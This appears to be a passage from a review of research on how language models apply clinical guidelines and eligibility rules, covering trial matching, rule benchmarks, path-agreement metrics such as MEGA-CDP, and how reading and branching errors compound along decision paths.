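In some guidelines, the order matters for some questions but not for others. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Oniani, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses one such guideline, adapted from US guidance, for treating COVID-19 outside hospital. Paxlovid is the first choice, followed by remdesivir and then molnupiravir. Each drug has its own conditions. For example, Paxlovid is unsuitable for patients whose other medicines interact with it, and remdesivir requires access to an infusion centre. A reader can check the conditions for one drug in any order, but the drugs are ranked by priority. One test patient, a 28-year-old with a transplanted kidney, could have either Paxlovid or remdesivir, and the correct answer is Paxlovid because it ranks higher.

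Three questions come before any drug: whether the patient has COVID-19, whether they need hospital care or extra oxygen, and whether they have risk factors for severe COVID-19. Only patients with risk factors are considered for a drug. Another test patient could receive remdesivir at a nearby centre, but he needs oxygen. Remdesivir is the wrong answer for him because his path ends at the second question, with a referral to other guidance.

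The tree has eight leaves and thirteen paths to them. The researchers wrote three patients for each path, 39 in all. The easy descriptions stay close to the guideline's wording, the medium ones use synonyms, and the hard ones add irrelevant details. Four models received them in four ways:

- **Decision tree:** A program puts one node's question at a time to the model, then asks it to reduce its own reply to yes or no. The program chooses the next node.
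- **Worked examples:** One prompt contains the guideline as seven if-else steps, along with five solved cases.
- **Graph:** The prompt contains program code that defines the guideline as a graph, again with five solved cases. The model picks the nodes that fit the patient and joins them into a path.
- **No guideline:** The model receives only the patient's description and the question.

The table gives F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong and missed recommendations. Each is an average of four runs.

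| Model | Decision tree | Worked examples | Graph | No guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-13b | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The last column is a poor baseline because the researchers had revised the guideline on their own physicians' advice, so no model could have recalled it exactly. Comparing the three methods that supply the guideline is more useful. GPT-4 did almost as well with one long prompt as when the program directed it, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gained more from the program. This fits the idea that weaker models had trouble keeping their place in the tree, though the methods also differed in their examples and number of calls.

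The physicians' ratings are harder to interpret. Two of the paper's authors, both physicians, rated seven responses from each of the seven best combinations for incorrect content, omissions and possible harm, without knowing which model produced them. GPT-4 with the decision tree had the perfect F-score but the lowest rating, 1.10 out of 2, while GPT-4 with worked examples scored 2.00. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but with only seven responses per combination, three or four bad ones would be enough to cause it.

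These models are outdated, but the decision-tree program has a limitation that would affect any model. It accepts only yes or no at each node and stops with an error if it gets anything else, so a model that doesn't know a patient's kidney function has to guess or trigger the error.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

Clinical trials are the largest medical use of eligibility rules that researchers have tested with language models. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system, TrialGPT, which is built on GPT-4. For each criterion, TrialGPT writes an explanation, identifies the relevant sentences in the patient's notes and assigns a label. The labels for an exclusion criterion are "excluded", "not excluded", "not applicable" and "not enough information", the last of which lets the system report that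 a fact is missing.

Three physicians checked 1,015 criteria from 105 patient-trial pairs. TrialGPT's labels matched their consensus for 87.3% of the criteria, while each physician's own labels matched it for 88.7% to 90.0%. The comparison slightly favours the physicians because they helped form the consensus. TrialGPT identified every case in which a patient clearly met an exclusion criterion. It had more trouble distinguishing "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", as with the unmentioned pancreatitis.

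Trials in this sample had about ten criteria each. If errors were independent, a system that is right on 87.3% of criteria would label all ten correctly 26% of the time, and a physician who is right on 90% would do so 35% of the time. The final verdict would be right more often than that, because one correctly identified failure is enough to rule a patient out, whatever the other labels are. Eligible patients are harder to classify because every criterion has to be labeled correctly.

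This may be why requiring a match on every criterion works poorly in practice. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) reports that this rule often excludes patients who may still be eligible, and cites a study that did better by giving important criteria more weight. TrialGPT combines the labels into scores and uses them to rank trials. A ranking helps reviewers decide which records to read first, but a patient can rank highly and still fail a criterion that bars her from the trial.

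Later studies report better results on individual criteria but mixed results per patient. The 2026 review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that a system called RECTIFIER was right 97.9% to 100% of the time on each of 13 criteria for a heart-failure trial, compared with 91.7% to 100% for the study staff. RECTIFIER's task was easier than TrialGPT's because it checked the same 13 criteria for every patient, while TrialGPT has to handle whatever criteria a trial has.

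*Translating evidence into practice*, a 2026 study from San Antonio, adapted TrialGPT to real hospital records with a locally run model. In a test set of 149, the system found 81.8% of the eligible patients and correctly rejected 97.8% of the others, and 75.0% of those it selected were truly eligible. These percentages fit only one set of counts, in which the system found nine of eleven eligible patients and wrongly selected three others. In a smaller comparison, manual screening found only 36.4% of the eligible patients, so the system's advantage is probably nine patients against four.

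Another 2026 study, *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, tested three models on 341 patient-trial pairs. Mistral-7B, by far the smallest, found 92.2% of the eligible matches, while GPT-4.5 found 83.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.3%. A model that accepted nearly everyone would also do well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that Mistral applied the rules better. All three models disagreed with human reviewers more often on longer criteria, perhaps partly because exceptions make criteria longer.

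The physicians also checked TrialGPT's explanations and judged 87.8% correct, 9.7% partly correct and 2.6% incorrect. The paper calls the explanations "faithful", but the physicians judged whether the explanations were right about the patient, not whether the labels depended on them.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tries to close this gap with a system called VERDICT. A language model translates the trial's criteria into a logical formula and marks each fact about the patient as observed, filled in by a stated policy on missing data, or unresolved. A solver, ordinary software for logic problems, then makes the decision. It classes the patient as eligible if some way of filling in the unresolved facts would satisfy the formula, and lists the assumptions required. For the woman with diabetes, if no policy covered pancreatitis, the result would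 be "eligible, assuming that she has never had pancreatitis", and a clinician could then check that assumption.

VERDICT also names a smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision. One can test any system's stated reasons by changing those facts and seeing whether the decision changes. VERDICT always passes when the facts are changed within its formula, because the solver computes both decisions from that formula. The paper reports that matchers based only on language models often give reasons that are unfaithful to their own decisions. It also notes that the model can mistranslate the trial or the record, in which case the solver will reason correctly from the wrong facts.

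Some criteria depend on clinical judgement or describe a group of patients only vaguely, so they may not fit into a formula. *SatIR* (2026), the search system whose formulas VERDICT builds on, therefore leaves the final decision to a language model that reads the original text. Many trials also have several cohorts with different requirements. A patient needs to qualify for only one, so failing a criterion may rule out a cohort but not the whole trial.

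### Tests of rules with exceptions

Outside medicine, researchers have tested rule application on problems where a program can compute the right answer. For *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) wrote 816 problems about airline baggage fees, income tax and basketball contracts, and put the rules in the prompt. Under one airline rule, a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of the two surcharges. In one sample error, a model added surcharges of $200 and $30 to get $230, when the rule gives $200. The rules that models skipped most often were mostly ones like this, which apply only under certain conditions. Adding irrelevant rules to the prompt also made the answers worse.

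The researchers also converted rules from tables into if-then sentences. The models then applied more of the rules they needed, but their final answers hardly improved. This suggests that the format of a supplied guideline matters less than one might expect, at least for 2024 models.

On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o applied 91% of the relevant rules and applied them correctly 95% of the time, but got none of the 100 final answers right. In an eligibility check, one failed criterion can settle the answer, which makes errors on the others irrelevant. A tax calculation can't stop early in this way, and almost any error changes the total.

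Newer models do far better. o1-preview, the strongest model in the 2024 tests, solved 119 of the 300 tax problems without a worked example. Xiao and Cai gave the same problems to three 2026 models. GPT6 Luna solved 261, Haiku 5.5 solved 224 and Gemma 4 31B solved 220. These scores use corrected reference answers, because 27 of the originals were wrong. The program that produced the originals skipped a conditional rule, as the models also tend to do. The rule is to enter zero on the tax form if a certain subtraction gives a negative number.

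Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, paint a bleaker picture. They collected 6,232 problems about tax, baggage, immigration and housing law, and tested eight general-purpose models on the hardest ones. On the hard tax calculations, the best result was 44.4%, from o3, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it. But the researchers had selected these 35 cases for their difficulty and required answers to within a dollar. On 96 SARA tax questions with a tolerance of about 10%, Xiao and Cai found that their three models gave acceptable answers to between 87 and 91. (The original scoring program had accepted only 8 or 9 of them, because it deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million.)

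Dou and colleagues also compared direct answers with having the model translate the rules and facts into a program, which a computer then runs. Neither method was consistently better. On the hard baggage problems, o3 scored 90.8% with programs and worked examples, 37.8% with direct answers, and 18.5% with programs but no examples. On the hard tax calculations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2% with direct answers and about 22% with programs. A program applies its rules consistently, but the model still has to encode the rules correctly.

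Supplying some of the steps can also lower accuracy. Xiao and Cai gave their three models 69 bankruptcy problems about how much property creditors could take. All three solved every problem when given only the rules and facts. When the prompt also contained intermediate amounts from the original benchmark, some of which were too low, Haiku 5.5 solved 50 and the other two solved 66 and 65.

Even a program with explicit rules can reach the right answer by the wrong steps. In one tax case from *DeonticBench*, Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. Xiao and Cai found that the reference program counted Bob twice and left Alice out. The total was still $4,000, and the benchmark's scorer accepted the resulting tax.

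## Right answer and right path

In the tax case, two errors cancelled out, so the total was right. In START, even a single error can stay hidden, because four of the seven leaves are red. Patient B should get a red tag because he is breathing 34 times a minute. A model that overlooks his breathing rate and tags him red for the missing pulse reaches the right colour by the wrong branch.

Outcome accuracy is the share of patients for whom the model's final decision is the one the tree prescribes, *T*(*x*). Path agreement compares the narrated path with the reference path. Neither implies the other, as four possible answers about patients A and B illustrate. (Patient A can walk, so START makes him green at the first question, although he breathes fast and has chest pain.)

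| Patient | Narrated path | Answer | Path | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Cannot walk, is breathing, over 30 a minute | Red | Right | Right |
| B | Cannot walk, is breathing, no radial pulse | Red | Wrong | Right |
| A | Can walk | Red, because of the chest pain | Right | Wrong |
| A | Is breathing, over 30 a minute | Red | Wrong | Wrong |

The third row resembles something ChatGPT did in 2023, when it gave a woman a green tag because she could walk and then recommended a red one for her symptoms.

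Giving partial credit for the path further weakens the link between the path score and the right answer. The reference path for a yellow casualty has five steps. A model that gets four of them right and then wrongly reports that the casualty does not obey commands matches 80% of the path but gives the wrong colour.

A researcher who records only the final decision cannot tell the first two rows apart. MedGUIDE has this limitation because Li and colleagues score only the chosen option. To compare paths, a researcher also needs a reference path for every patient, written steps from the model, and a rule for scoring partial matches.

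### How MEGA-CDP compares two paths

The largest test of this kind so far appears to be MEGA-CDP, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*. They collected 2,274 clinical guidelines from 2020 to 2025, in English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 turned the text of each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions and quoted the sentences that supported each node. Listing every route from the first question to a leaf gave 42,353 reference paths, and GPT-5.2 wrote a vignette to fit each one.

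The test set has 7,458 of these cases, from 440 guidelines. A typical path has six questions and the longest has 31. The model under test receives the vignette and the text of the guideline, but not the tree. It has to write numbered steps, each about a single finding, and finish with one conclusion from the guideline or a statement that the guideline does not apply. This is harder than following the START prompt given earlier, because the model has to work out the tree from the prose before following it.

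Narrated steps rarely use the same words as the reference steps, and there may be more or fewer of them. Chen and colleagues therefore use another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to compare every reference step with every narrated step. It scores each pair from 1 (unrelated or contradictory) to 5 (the same decision with the same logic). The researchers average each pair's scores over five runs and rescale the average to between 0 and 1. The pair's mismatch is 1 minus the rescaled score.

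The next task is to decide which steps to compare with which. The paper uses dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences of different lengths while keeping each in its own order. The alignment starts by pairing the two first steps and ends by pairing the two last ones. In between, each new pair moves one step forward in one sequence or in both, so that a single step can have several partners but none can go without. Among all such alignments, the method picks the one with the lowest total mismatch. The pathway consistency cost is the average along that alignment:

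cost = (sum of the mismatches) / (number of pairs)

A cost of 0 means that the paths match completely, and higher costs are worse.

For patient B, the reference steps are "walks?", "breathing?" and "rate over 30?", but a model narrates only "walks?" and "rate over 30?". If the mismatch is 0 between identical questions and 0.8 between different ones, the two narrated steps each match their reference step at 0. "Breathing?" has no counterpart, so it must also be paired with one of those narrated steps, at 0.8. The average mismatch over the three pairs is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

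Now suppose instead that the model narrates "walks?", "breathing?" and "radial pulse?", the right colour by the wrong branch. The mismatches are 0, 0 and 0.8, so the cost is again 0.27. Yet the two deviations are quite different. Someone who breathes 34 times a minute is obviously breathing, so the first model left out a question whose answer it had already given. The second model never used the finding that determines B's colour. (A judge might well accept "34 breaths a minute" as an answer to both questions, which would bring the first cost down to 0.)

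Because of the averaging, padding a path with restatements can also improve its score. If the first model spreads "walks?" over two lines and the judge accepts each as a full match, the alignment has four pairs and the cost falls to 0.20.

### Results for 16 models

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models in two settings. In one, the model reads a complete vignette. In the other, it must get the facts by asking a simulated patient yes-or-no questions one at a time, and these questions count as the narrated path. The table shows half the models.

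| Model | Cost, vignette | Accuracy, vignette | Cost, asking | Accuracy, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.41% | 63.06% | 67.43% | 23.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.42% | 75.38% | 55.92% | 45.40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.61% | 65.14% | 65.32% | 28.73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.23% | 75.81% | 63.66% | 26.64% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 34.29% | 62.97% | 61.95% | 16.61% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50.17% | 62.98% | 72.61% | 22.67% |
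| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 37.26% | 63.94% | 58.27% | 22.03% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 51.31% | 66.21% | 69.15% | 26.30% |

When given a vignette, GPT-5.4 had the best paths but only middling accuracy. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy but much worse paths, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on both. Across all 16 models, the published path costs (lower is better) and accuracies correlate at only about −0.24, where −1 would mean that better paths always came with better answers. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how closely its steps match the guideline's.

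The two Qwen3-30B models have nearly identical accuracy, but the "thinking" variant, which writes out reasoning before its answer, has a cost almost 16 points higher. The plain Qwen3-Next model also does better than its thinking variant, by about 14 points. On a simpler measure from the same paper, the share of reference steps that a model gives in the right order, the plain Qwen3-30B model scores 68% and its thinking variant 47%.

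Reasoning may make a model worse at following guidelines, or the model may just leave steps out of its answer because it has already worked through them in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not compare the reasoning with the answer, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Models did far worse when they had to ask for the facts. On average, the path cost rose by 26.98 percentage points, to about 67%, and accuracy fell by 40.51 points, to about 25%. Part of the decline came from failures to follow the required format. GPT-5.4 completed only three quarters of its dialogues in that format, and one small medical model completed 24%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% and still lost 30 points of accuracy.

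The simulated patient may also account for some of the loss. When the vignette does not answer a question, the patient is instructed to assume something realistic and answer yes or no. A model that strays from the reference path then receives an invented fact, which could send it to a different leaf even if it applies the guideline correctly from then on.

Still, there is other evidence that models are bad at gathering information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports on 32 models that had to request clinical facts one item per turn. Models that obtained more of the available facts tended to do better overall, with a correlation of 0.69. On average, the models also scored 23 points higher for diagnostic accuracy than for weighing the diagnosis against its alternatives, which was the weakest component for all 32.

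### Omission, skipping, reversal and redundancy

Chen and colleagues print one dialogue in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct decision but deviated from the reference path in four ways: omission, skipping, reversal and redundancy. An omission leaves out a step. Skipping seems to mean jumping over part of the path, so it differs from omission mainly in degree. A reversal changes the order of steps, and a redundancy adds a step that is not in the path.

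START illustrates what each of them does. For a yellow casualty, the reference path is walking, breathing, rate, circulation, and commands. The costs below again use a mismatch of 0.8 between any two different questions.

| Deviation | Narrated path | Cost | Would the same procedure give someone else the wrong colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Walking, breathing, rate, commands | 0.16 | Yes, a casualty whose only bad finding is poor circulation |
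| Skipping | Walking, commands | 0.48 | Yes, anyone who obeys commands but breathes too fast or has poor circulation |
| Reversal | Walking, breathing, circulation, rate, commands | About 0.3 | No |
| Redundancy | Walking, breathing, rate, circulation, chest pain, commands | 0.13 | Only if the model acts on the chest pain |

The reversal counts as about twice as large a deviation as the omission, but it is harmless because a bad result at either question leads to red. The omission would turn a red casualty yellow. The measure reflects how closely the paths resemble each other, so someone who wants to know how dangerous a deviation is has to look at what the affected nodes decide.

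A cruder way to look for omissions is to count steps. *CPGPrompt* subtracts the number of steps in the guideline's path from the number its system took. The differences were consistently negative, so the system tended to stop too early. The paper attributes this to guideline trees putting the most urgent criteria first, which means a system that is quick to act on them exits near the top. It describes this as a cautious bias that can be beneficial, since urgent cases are rarely missed.

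The effect of stopping too early depends on the tree. START's first leaf is green, the least urgent category for a living casualty, so a system that stopped at the first question too often would undertriage. Counting steps also can't show which ones are missing, and a path of the right length can consist of the wrong questions.

### How far to trust the cost

The main evidence for MEGA-CDP's measure is a comparison with human preferences. Two people looked at 200 pairs of narrated paths and chose the path in each pair that was closer to the reference. The measure matched their choices 90% of the time, which is also how often they agreed with each other. All the pairs came from the dialogues, so the comparison doesn't directly cover the vignette results, including GPT-5.4's 28.41%.

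The ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers, which vary widely with the scoring method. GPT-5.4 has a cost of 28.41% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, 18.49% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and 62.88% with BERTScore, a formula for comparing the meaning of two texts. It comes first every time, which is some evidence that its lead isn't due to an OpenAI judge favouring an OpenAI model. However, GPT-5.2 wrote the reference paths, and GPT-5.4 could still have an advantage because it may divide up a guideline in the same way.

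The two people who compared paths assumed the reference paths were correct. Chen and colleagues checked the material from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and fewer than 1% of the vignettes. They were looking for contradictions and unsupported logic, but a tree can have neither and still be one of several that fit the text. For example, a guideline that requires a normal pulse and a normal temperature usually doesn't specify which to check first. The tree must put one first, and a model that picks the other order is marked down for the reversal.

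Valid paths can also differ in how finely they divide the steps. For example, one person may draw START's circulation question as a single node and another as two. MEGA-CDP reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by limiting each step to one finding in both the trees and the models' answers.

Flowcharts would have avoided much of this, since they fix the order of the steps and how finely they are divided. But Chen and colleagues left out guidelines that are mostly flowcharts and chose ones that are mostly text. MEGA-CDP therefore tests how well models find a path in prose, and its scores may be a poor guide to how they would follow START when the whole tree is in the prompt.

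The vignettes have a weakness that matters more for whether models reach right answers by wrong paths. GPT-5.2 was told to include the findings on the reference path and add nothing else. Under those rules, patient B's vignette would mention that he cannot walk, is breathing and takes 34 breaths a minute. It would leave out his missing pulse and failure to obey commands, so only one branch to red would be available. A model could do quite well by restating the vignette in order, without much use of the guideline. Real records contain many findings that the path does not need. In the dialogues, a model has no vignette to restate, which may be another reason its scores are so much lower there.

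A later paper makes it possible to estimate how good a score can get. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, ran the same 7,458 cases with a system called MedDEx. A language model extracts the findings from the vignette, and ordinary software then runs the guideline's rules on them. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, MedDEx reached the right conclusion in 96.29% of cases, compared with 83.17% for Qwen3-8B alone. Path similarity rose much less, from 77.60% to 80.74%. (This is a variant of the measure that pairs steps more freely, with 100% as the best score.)

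Software that runs a tree cannot take a wrong branch, and the model can't have misread very many findings if so many of its conclusions were correct. Most of the paths should therefore be right as well. The missing 19 points are probably due largely to wording, level of detail and the judge, and a model with 80% similarity may be close to the practical maximum.

The two papers' percentages also mean little outside their own set-ups. Chen and colleagues report 60.94% accuracy for Qwen3-8B, while Lu and colleagues report 83.17% on the same cases, so they must have prompted or scored the model differently.

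Even a perfect score would establish only path agreement, not faithfulness.

### When more than one path is valid

A tree like START has exactly one path for each patient, but elsewhere in medicine different paths can lead to the same answer. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) call this "path multiplicity" in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. Their example is when to use a sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. A British and a Brazilian guideline support the same answer through different sequences of steps. If a researcher compares every answer with only one guideline's path, a model that correctly follows the other guideline will get a low score.

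The strength of this objection depends on the prompt. If the prompt contains a definite tree and an instruction to follow it, a different path is a deviation even if another medical society would approve of it. The objection is much stronger when a model answers from memory, as Bhatt and Zitnik's models do. They trained Qwen3-14B in different ways and used MedGUIDE's cancer questions, with a second score for how well the narrated steps followed the guideline.

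| Training of Qwen3-14B | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Correct answers and reference paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| GUIDER, their own method | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on correct answers raised accuracy by almost 26 points and adherence by only 6. Adding the reference paths raised adherence by another 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. Meditron-3-8B, an off-the-shelf medical model, scored 34.7 on accuracy and 62.3 on adherence. It was wrong far more often than the model trained on answers, yet its steps were closer to the guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general-purpose model, scored 70.0 on accuracy and 67.2 on adherence.

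Bhatt and Zitnik partly attribute the loss of accuracy to a "path–answer gap", meaning that a valid path can end in a step other than the answer to the question. For example, a path might end with "order a troponin test" when the question was about treatment. This can happen in general, but it is a poor explanation for the results on MedGUIDE, because when Li and colleagues had language models write its questions, they required the correct answer to match the last node of the path exactly. A model that followed the path to the end would therefore reach the answer. It seems more likely that the trained model often described the early steps correctly and then went wrong, which would earn partial credit for adherence and none for accuracy.

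GUIDER has the model generate four candidate paths for each patient, rather than holding it to a single path, and gives more weight to those that cover more of the reference. The model then writes a path and an answer. If the answer is correct, the model earns extra reward for a path that resembles the candidates. This improved both scores, but the comparison of paths is rudimentary. It counts shared words, so it treats two steps that describe the same test in different terms as different. The candidates also come from the model itself, so they can contain its mistakes.

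Other researchers avoid the problem by not comparing sequences. Shen and colleagues measured "reasoning recall", the share of important steps in a clinician's written reasoning that also appear in the model's. Their 9-billion-parameter model recovered 62.77% of them, against 50.78% for GPT-5. Recall doesn't depend on the order of the steps or on whether the model adds redundant ones, so it can reveal missing steps but not steps in the wrong order. Shen and colleagues also had physicians do a blind comparison of the two models' reasoning on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. Using only these cases is a good way to keep a correct diagnosis from making one model's reasoning look better, though 30 is a small sample.

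*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) moves further from decision trees and scores six stages of an answer separately, including finding the relevant facts, calculating any clinical score, applying the evidence and recommending what to do next. These scores can show at which stage an answer fails, but a model could do well at every stage without following any particular tree.

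### Lung-cancer records traced by oncologists

Doctors can also supply the reference paths. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 physicians, 12 of them certified oncologists, trace 121 real patients with lung cancer through the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's decision tree. The physicians read each record, which averaged about 55,000 characters, and wrote down the identifier of every node on the patient's path, in order, up to a treatment recommendation or as far as the record allowed. They recorded 82 different paths and 48 different treatments.

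This test is far more realistic than a vignette written to fit its path, but it is also expensive. Certified physicians spent an average of 46.5 minutes on each record at $500 an hour, so each reference path cost almost $390. At that price, 7,458 paths would cost nearly $3 million, which helps explain why MEGA-CDP relies on a language model.

Every node has an identifier, so no judge has to interpret the wording. Path overlap is the number of nodes that appear in both paths, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference path for patient B has nodes N1, N2 and N4 and the model gives N1, N2 and N5, the paths share two of four distinct nodes, so the overlap is 0.5. The measure ignores order, so the correct path in reverse would still score 1. It also gives generous scores to paths that start well, because many routes through a tree share their first few nodes. The second measure,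 treatment match, requires the final treatment to be exactly right.

| Model | Path overlap | Treatment match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.483 | 0.364 |
| o3 | 0.477 | 0.364 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.441 | 0.322 |
| o4-mini | 0.433 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.419 | 0.355 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.388 | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.174 | 0.112 |

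The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The differences among the top six are within the margin of error, so the table can't show whether more reasoning helps GPT-5. Here, unlike in MEGA-CDP, models with better paths mostly had better answers too, perhaps because Llama 3.3 is so far behind on both measures.

The reference path is not always the one the guideline prescribes. If a patient's care had departed from the guideline, the instructions were to record the path the care had taken and mark it as non-compliant. Confusing compliant with non-compliant care was one of the models' most common errors. Some of the low scores therefore reflect difficulty in judging whether someone else followed the tree, which START does not require.

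A doctor with a new patient has no reference path to compare with. Unell and colleagues looked for a substitute by running each model ten times on every record and measuring how much the ten paths overlapped. For seven of the eight configurations in the table, more consistent paths tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.93, but for DeepSeek-R1 the correlation was −0.65. Disagreement between runs can therefore be a useful warning, but only after someone has checked that it works for the model in question.

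Two physicians independently traced 11 of the records. Their average path overlap was 0.692, and they chose the same final treatment in seven cases (0.636). With so few records, the true rate of agreement on treatment could be from about 35% to 85%. Two of the four disagreements were about whether the patient's care had complied with the guideline. In the third, one physician assumed something about the patient's history that was not in the record, and in the fourth, one physician got the tumour's stage wrong. Excluding the two compliance cases, the physicians agreed on seven out of nine, which the researchers regard as a realistic upper limit for a model.

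## Misreading a finding and taking the wrong branch

In one of the lung-cancer records that two physicians traced differently, one physician got the tumour's stage wrong. This is a reading error, a wrong answer to a node's question about the patient. It can lead to the wrong leaf even if every later step is correct. A branching error is a move to the wrong next node after a correct answer.

Take a casualty who cannot walk, breathes 26 times a minute, has a normal pulse and obeys commands. START makes her yellow. At node N4, the START prompt given earlier asks whether the breathing rate is 30 a minute or more, and a model could write any of these lines:

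| Quoted finding | Answer | Next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Breathing 26 times a minute" | NO | N5 | Correct |
| "Breathing 26 times a minute" | YES | RED | Reading error |
| "Breathing 26 times a minute" | NO | RED | Branching error |

Both errors give her a red tag, so a reader can't tell from the colour alone which one occurred. ChatGPT made the reading error in 2023, when it described 26 breaths a minute as "greater than 30". If a model notes that patient A can walk but tags him red for his chest pain, it has made a branching error, because YES at N1 leads to green.

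The two errors need different remedies, because ordinary software can check the moves, or make them itself, but can't interpret a description in prose.

### How errors add up along a path

Suppose a model handles each node correctly with probability *p*, and errors at different nodes are independent. The probability that it handles all *k* nodes of a path correctly is then *p*^*k*.

| Correct at each node | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes |
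|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A model that is right 95% of the time at each node gets only 60% of ten-node paths completely right. To get 90% of them right, it would have to be right about 99% of the time at each node.

Multiplying per-node accuracies shows how errors can add up along a path, but it predicts whole-path accuracy poorly because errors tend to cluster in the same patients. For example, a model might make no errors on the 80% of vignettes that are clearly written and be right at only 75% of nodes on the rest. Its average would still be 95% per node, but it would get 85% of five-node paths and 81% of ten-node paths completely right, compared with 77% and 60% under the formula.

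The formula gives the chance that the whole path is correct, but an incorrect path can still end in the right outcome. For a yellow casualty in START, any error on the path changes the colour, so at 95% accuracy per node the path and the colour are both right 77% of the time. Patient B's three-node path is right 86% of the time, but his colour is right at least 90% of the time, because a model that misreads his breathing rate goes on to check his pulse, which is missing, and probably still tags him red.

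### Leaving the branching to a program

Branching errors disappear if the model never chooses a branch, as in Oniani and colleagues' decision-tree method for COVID-19 treatment. An outer program stores the tree, asks the model one question at a time and looks up where each answer leads. With START, the program would ask three questions about patient B.

*MEDDM* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early engine of this kind, along with 1,202 trees extracted from medical flowcharts. At each node the model can answer "yes", "no" or "unable to determine". If it can't determine the answer, it writes a question for the patient, and the program repeats the node with the patient's reply added, so the model isn't forced to guess a missing fact. If the patient doesn't know either, the program converts the rest of the tree below that node into if-else text, and the model goes back to doing the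 branching itself, using the text to suggest possible diagnoses. The paper includes a sample conversation but doesn't report how often the engine reaches the right leaf.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later tested the reading step on a large scale in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*. Their system stored 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide as code. GPT-4o-mini only had to judge whether a patient's reply to the current question was on topic, whether it answered the question, whether it meant yes or no, and whether it was certain. The program moved on only after a definite yes or no. On 37,200 replies written by language models, the system's response was acceptable 99.10% of the time.

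"Acceptable" includes staying at the same node. For replies that were vague on purpose, the score was 99.69%, but the model gave a certain and correct reading of only 23.5% of them. Asking again is a sensible response to a vague reply, so the score reflects how well the system avoids wrong moves more than how quickly it advances through the tree. Each test was a single reply to a single question, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes them as more than 30,000 "simulated patient interactions", which sounds like whole conversations.

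If the system were 99.10% accurate at every node and its errors were independent, it would get through ten nodes without a wrong move 91% of the time. It was less accurate at choosing the flowchart, picking the right one for 84.66% of opening statements. The errors often occurred because related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, appeared together. After choosing the wrong flowchart, the system can read every answer correctly and still give the patient advice meant for another complaint.

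### CPGPrompt on three guidelines

*CPGPrompt*, the January 2026 system whose runs tended to stop too early, also tests complete runs. Its researchers had a language model convert guidelines on headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer into trees. Each node has a question, an action to take if the answer is yes, and a next node if the answer is no, so any "yes" ends the run. In START, by contrast, "yes, she is breathing" leads to another question.

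A language model also wrote 323 vignettes from the trees. Some describe one positive finding, some several, some combine a positive finding with an explicit denial of another, and some meet none of the criteria. Three clinicians reviewed ten vignettes from each guideline and asked only for small wording changes. GPT-4o then answered the questions, and the researchers ran the whole set five times.

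They scored each run on whether it correctly referred the patient and on whether it ended in exactly the right action. The F-scores below come from the paper's results table, since the abstract gives slightly different ones.

| Guideline | Vignettes | Possible actions | Referral | Exact pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Lower back pain | 99 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
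| Prostate cancer | 96 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

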